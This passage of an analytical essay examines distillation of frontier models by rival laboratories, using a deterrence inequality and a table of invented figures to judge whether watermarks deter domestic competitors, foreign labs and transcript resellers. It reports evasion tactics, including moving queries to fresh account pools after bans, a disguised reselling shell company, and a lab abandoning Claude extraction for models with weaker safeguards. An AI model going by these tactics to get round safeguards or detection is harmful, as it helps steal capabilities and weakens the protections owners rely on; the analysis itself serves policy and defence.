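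The laboratories don't seem to have lost many customers either. Chan reported in September that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 were gaining ground in the United States. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its queries to a second pool. One simple reading, based on the inequality, is that a laboratory Anthropic had already named knew it was likely to be caught again, so its p was close to 1. If it carried on anyway, it must have expected L to be smaller than the saving.

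ByteDance, however, may have been deterred. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance owned TikTok, whose American business already faced calls for a ban in 2023, so it had an unusual amount to lose from a scandal. That is only a possible motive, and the decision came years before Anthropic named anyone. Still, the case suggests that a large enough potential loss (L) can influence a company before anyone is accused.

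MiniMax's conduct also suggests that it has something to lose if exposed. Its reselling service operates through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Disguising the service takes money and effort, which MiniMax may have spent to protect its reputation, though it may only have wanted to keep its accounts open.

Naming a laboratory publicly can also expose it to punishment by its own customers. Anthropic revealed that Moonshot had forwarded surveillance data from a user probably affiliated with China's military, and that DeepSeek had forwarded material containing working passwords for a Russian government database. Both sets of data went to an American company without the users' knowledge. Such customers could punish a laboratory far more severely than an American court could, though it is unclear whether any has done so. The punishment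 would also be for leaking their data, so a laboratory that extracted Claude without forwarding customers' requests would avoid it.

There is clearer evidence that technical obstacles change what laboratories do. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards spoiled its attempts, then switched to two other models because it judged their safeguards weaker. In November, The Business Times reported that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation, according to an unnamed source. One anonymous source is weak evidence for the cause of a delay, and the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. But both reports describe thieves responding to a higher E, as the inequality predicts.

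Anthropic seems to have limited confidence that its terms deter violations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that using safeguards to enforce the ban on competing models avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

### Three kinds of thief

Among potential thieves, a watermark is most likely to deter a domestic competitor. The competitor has to sell the copy to profit from it, so the owner can test the copy. A court can reach the competitor's offices, employees and bank accounts, and can order it to hand over its training records. The watermark only needs to provide enough evidence to justify asking for those records. The competitor's loss if caught, L, could include damages, legal fees, lost customers and the loss of access to the owner's API.

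None of the campaigns described above involved such a competitor, so this judgement is based more on the legal position than on observed behaviour. A defendant might also argue that the industry has long tolerated the practice. According to Interconnects, some very prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini.

For a foreign laboratory, the probability of being caught (p) may already be high without a watermark, at least if it sends millions of queries. The loss it would face if caught (L) has been low. L also varies by laboratory, because Alibaba has shares listed in New York and a large international business, while a smaller company may have little outside China to seize. If a laboratory publishes its model's weights, a court can't later recall the copies people have downloaded.

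A watermark could still matter to this thief indirectly. Beijing can call Anthropic's account records groundless because nobody else can examine them. A neutral laboratory could repeat a watermark test on public weights, with a key registered in advance and independent models as controls. A government hesitating to impose sanctions, or a foreign customer deciding whether to buy, might find such evidence more useful than another count of fraudulent accounts. But the American government hesitated in June because of its relations with Beijing, and better evidence wouldn't have removed that reason.

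An anonymous reseller of transcripts trains no model, so the owner of the original model has no surrogate to test. If the owner finds the transcripts for sale, a text watermark can show that they came from its model, often more clearly than testing a surrogate trained on them would. The watermark usually can't show which account collected them, and the reseller's operators may be hard to find, let alone sue.

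A model's owner may not want to look very hard for theft. 许 reports that Anthropic admitted distillers are paying customers, which makes it easier for a provider to do nothing. A reseller who expects providers to think this way will assume a low probability of being caught (p).

The following figures are invented for a case where stealing is worth $900,000 to each thief, as in the earlier example, and removing a watermark would cost more than the expected penalty.

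| Thief | L ($) | p without a watermark | Expected penalty ($) | p with a surviving watermark | Expected penalty ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic competitor | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 0.6 | 3,000,000 |
| Foreign laboratory | 200,000 | 0.9 | 180,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Anonymous reseller | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

The watermark makes theft unprofitable only for the domestic competitor. For the foreign laboratory, perfect detection would add only $20,000 to the expected penalty. If trade sanctions raised its L to $2,000,000, the expected penalty would be $1,800,000 even without a watermark, and theft would be unprofitable. For the reseller, L would have to exceed $9,000,000 at the same p, which is implausible for a business that can abandon its name and start again.
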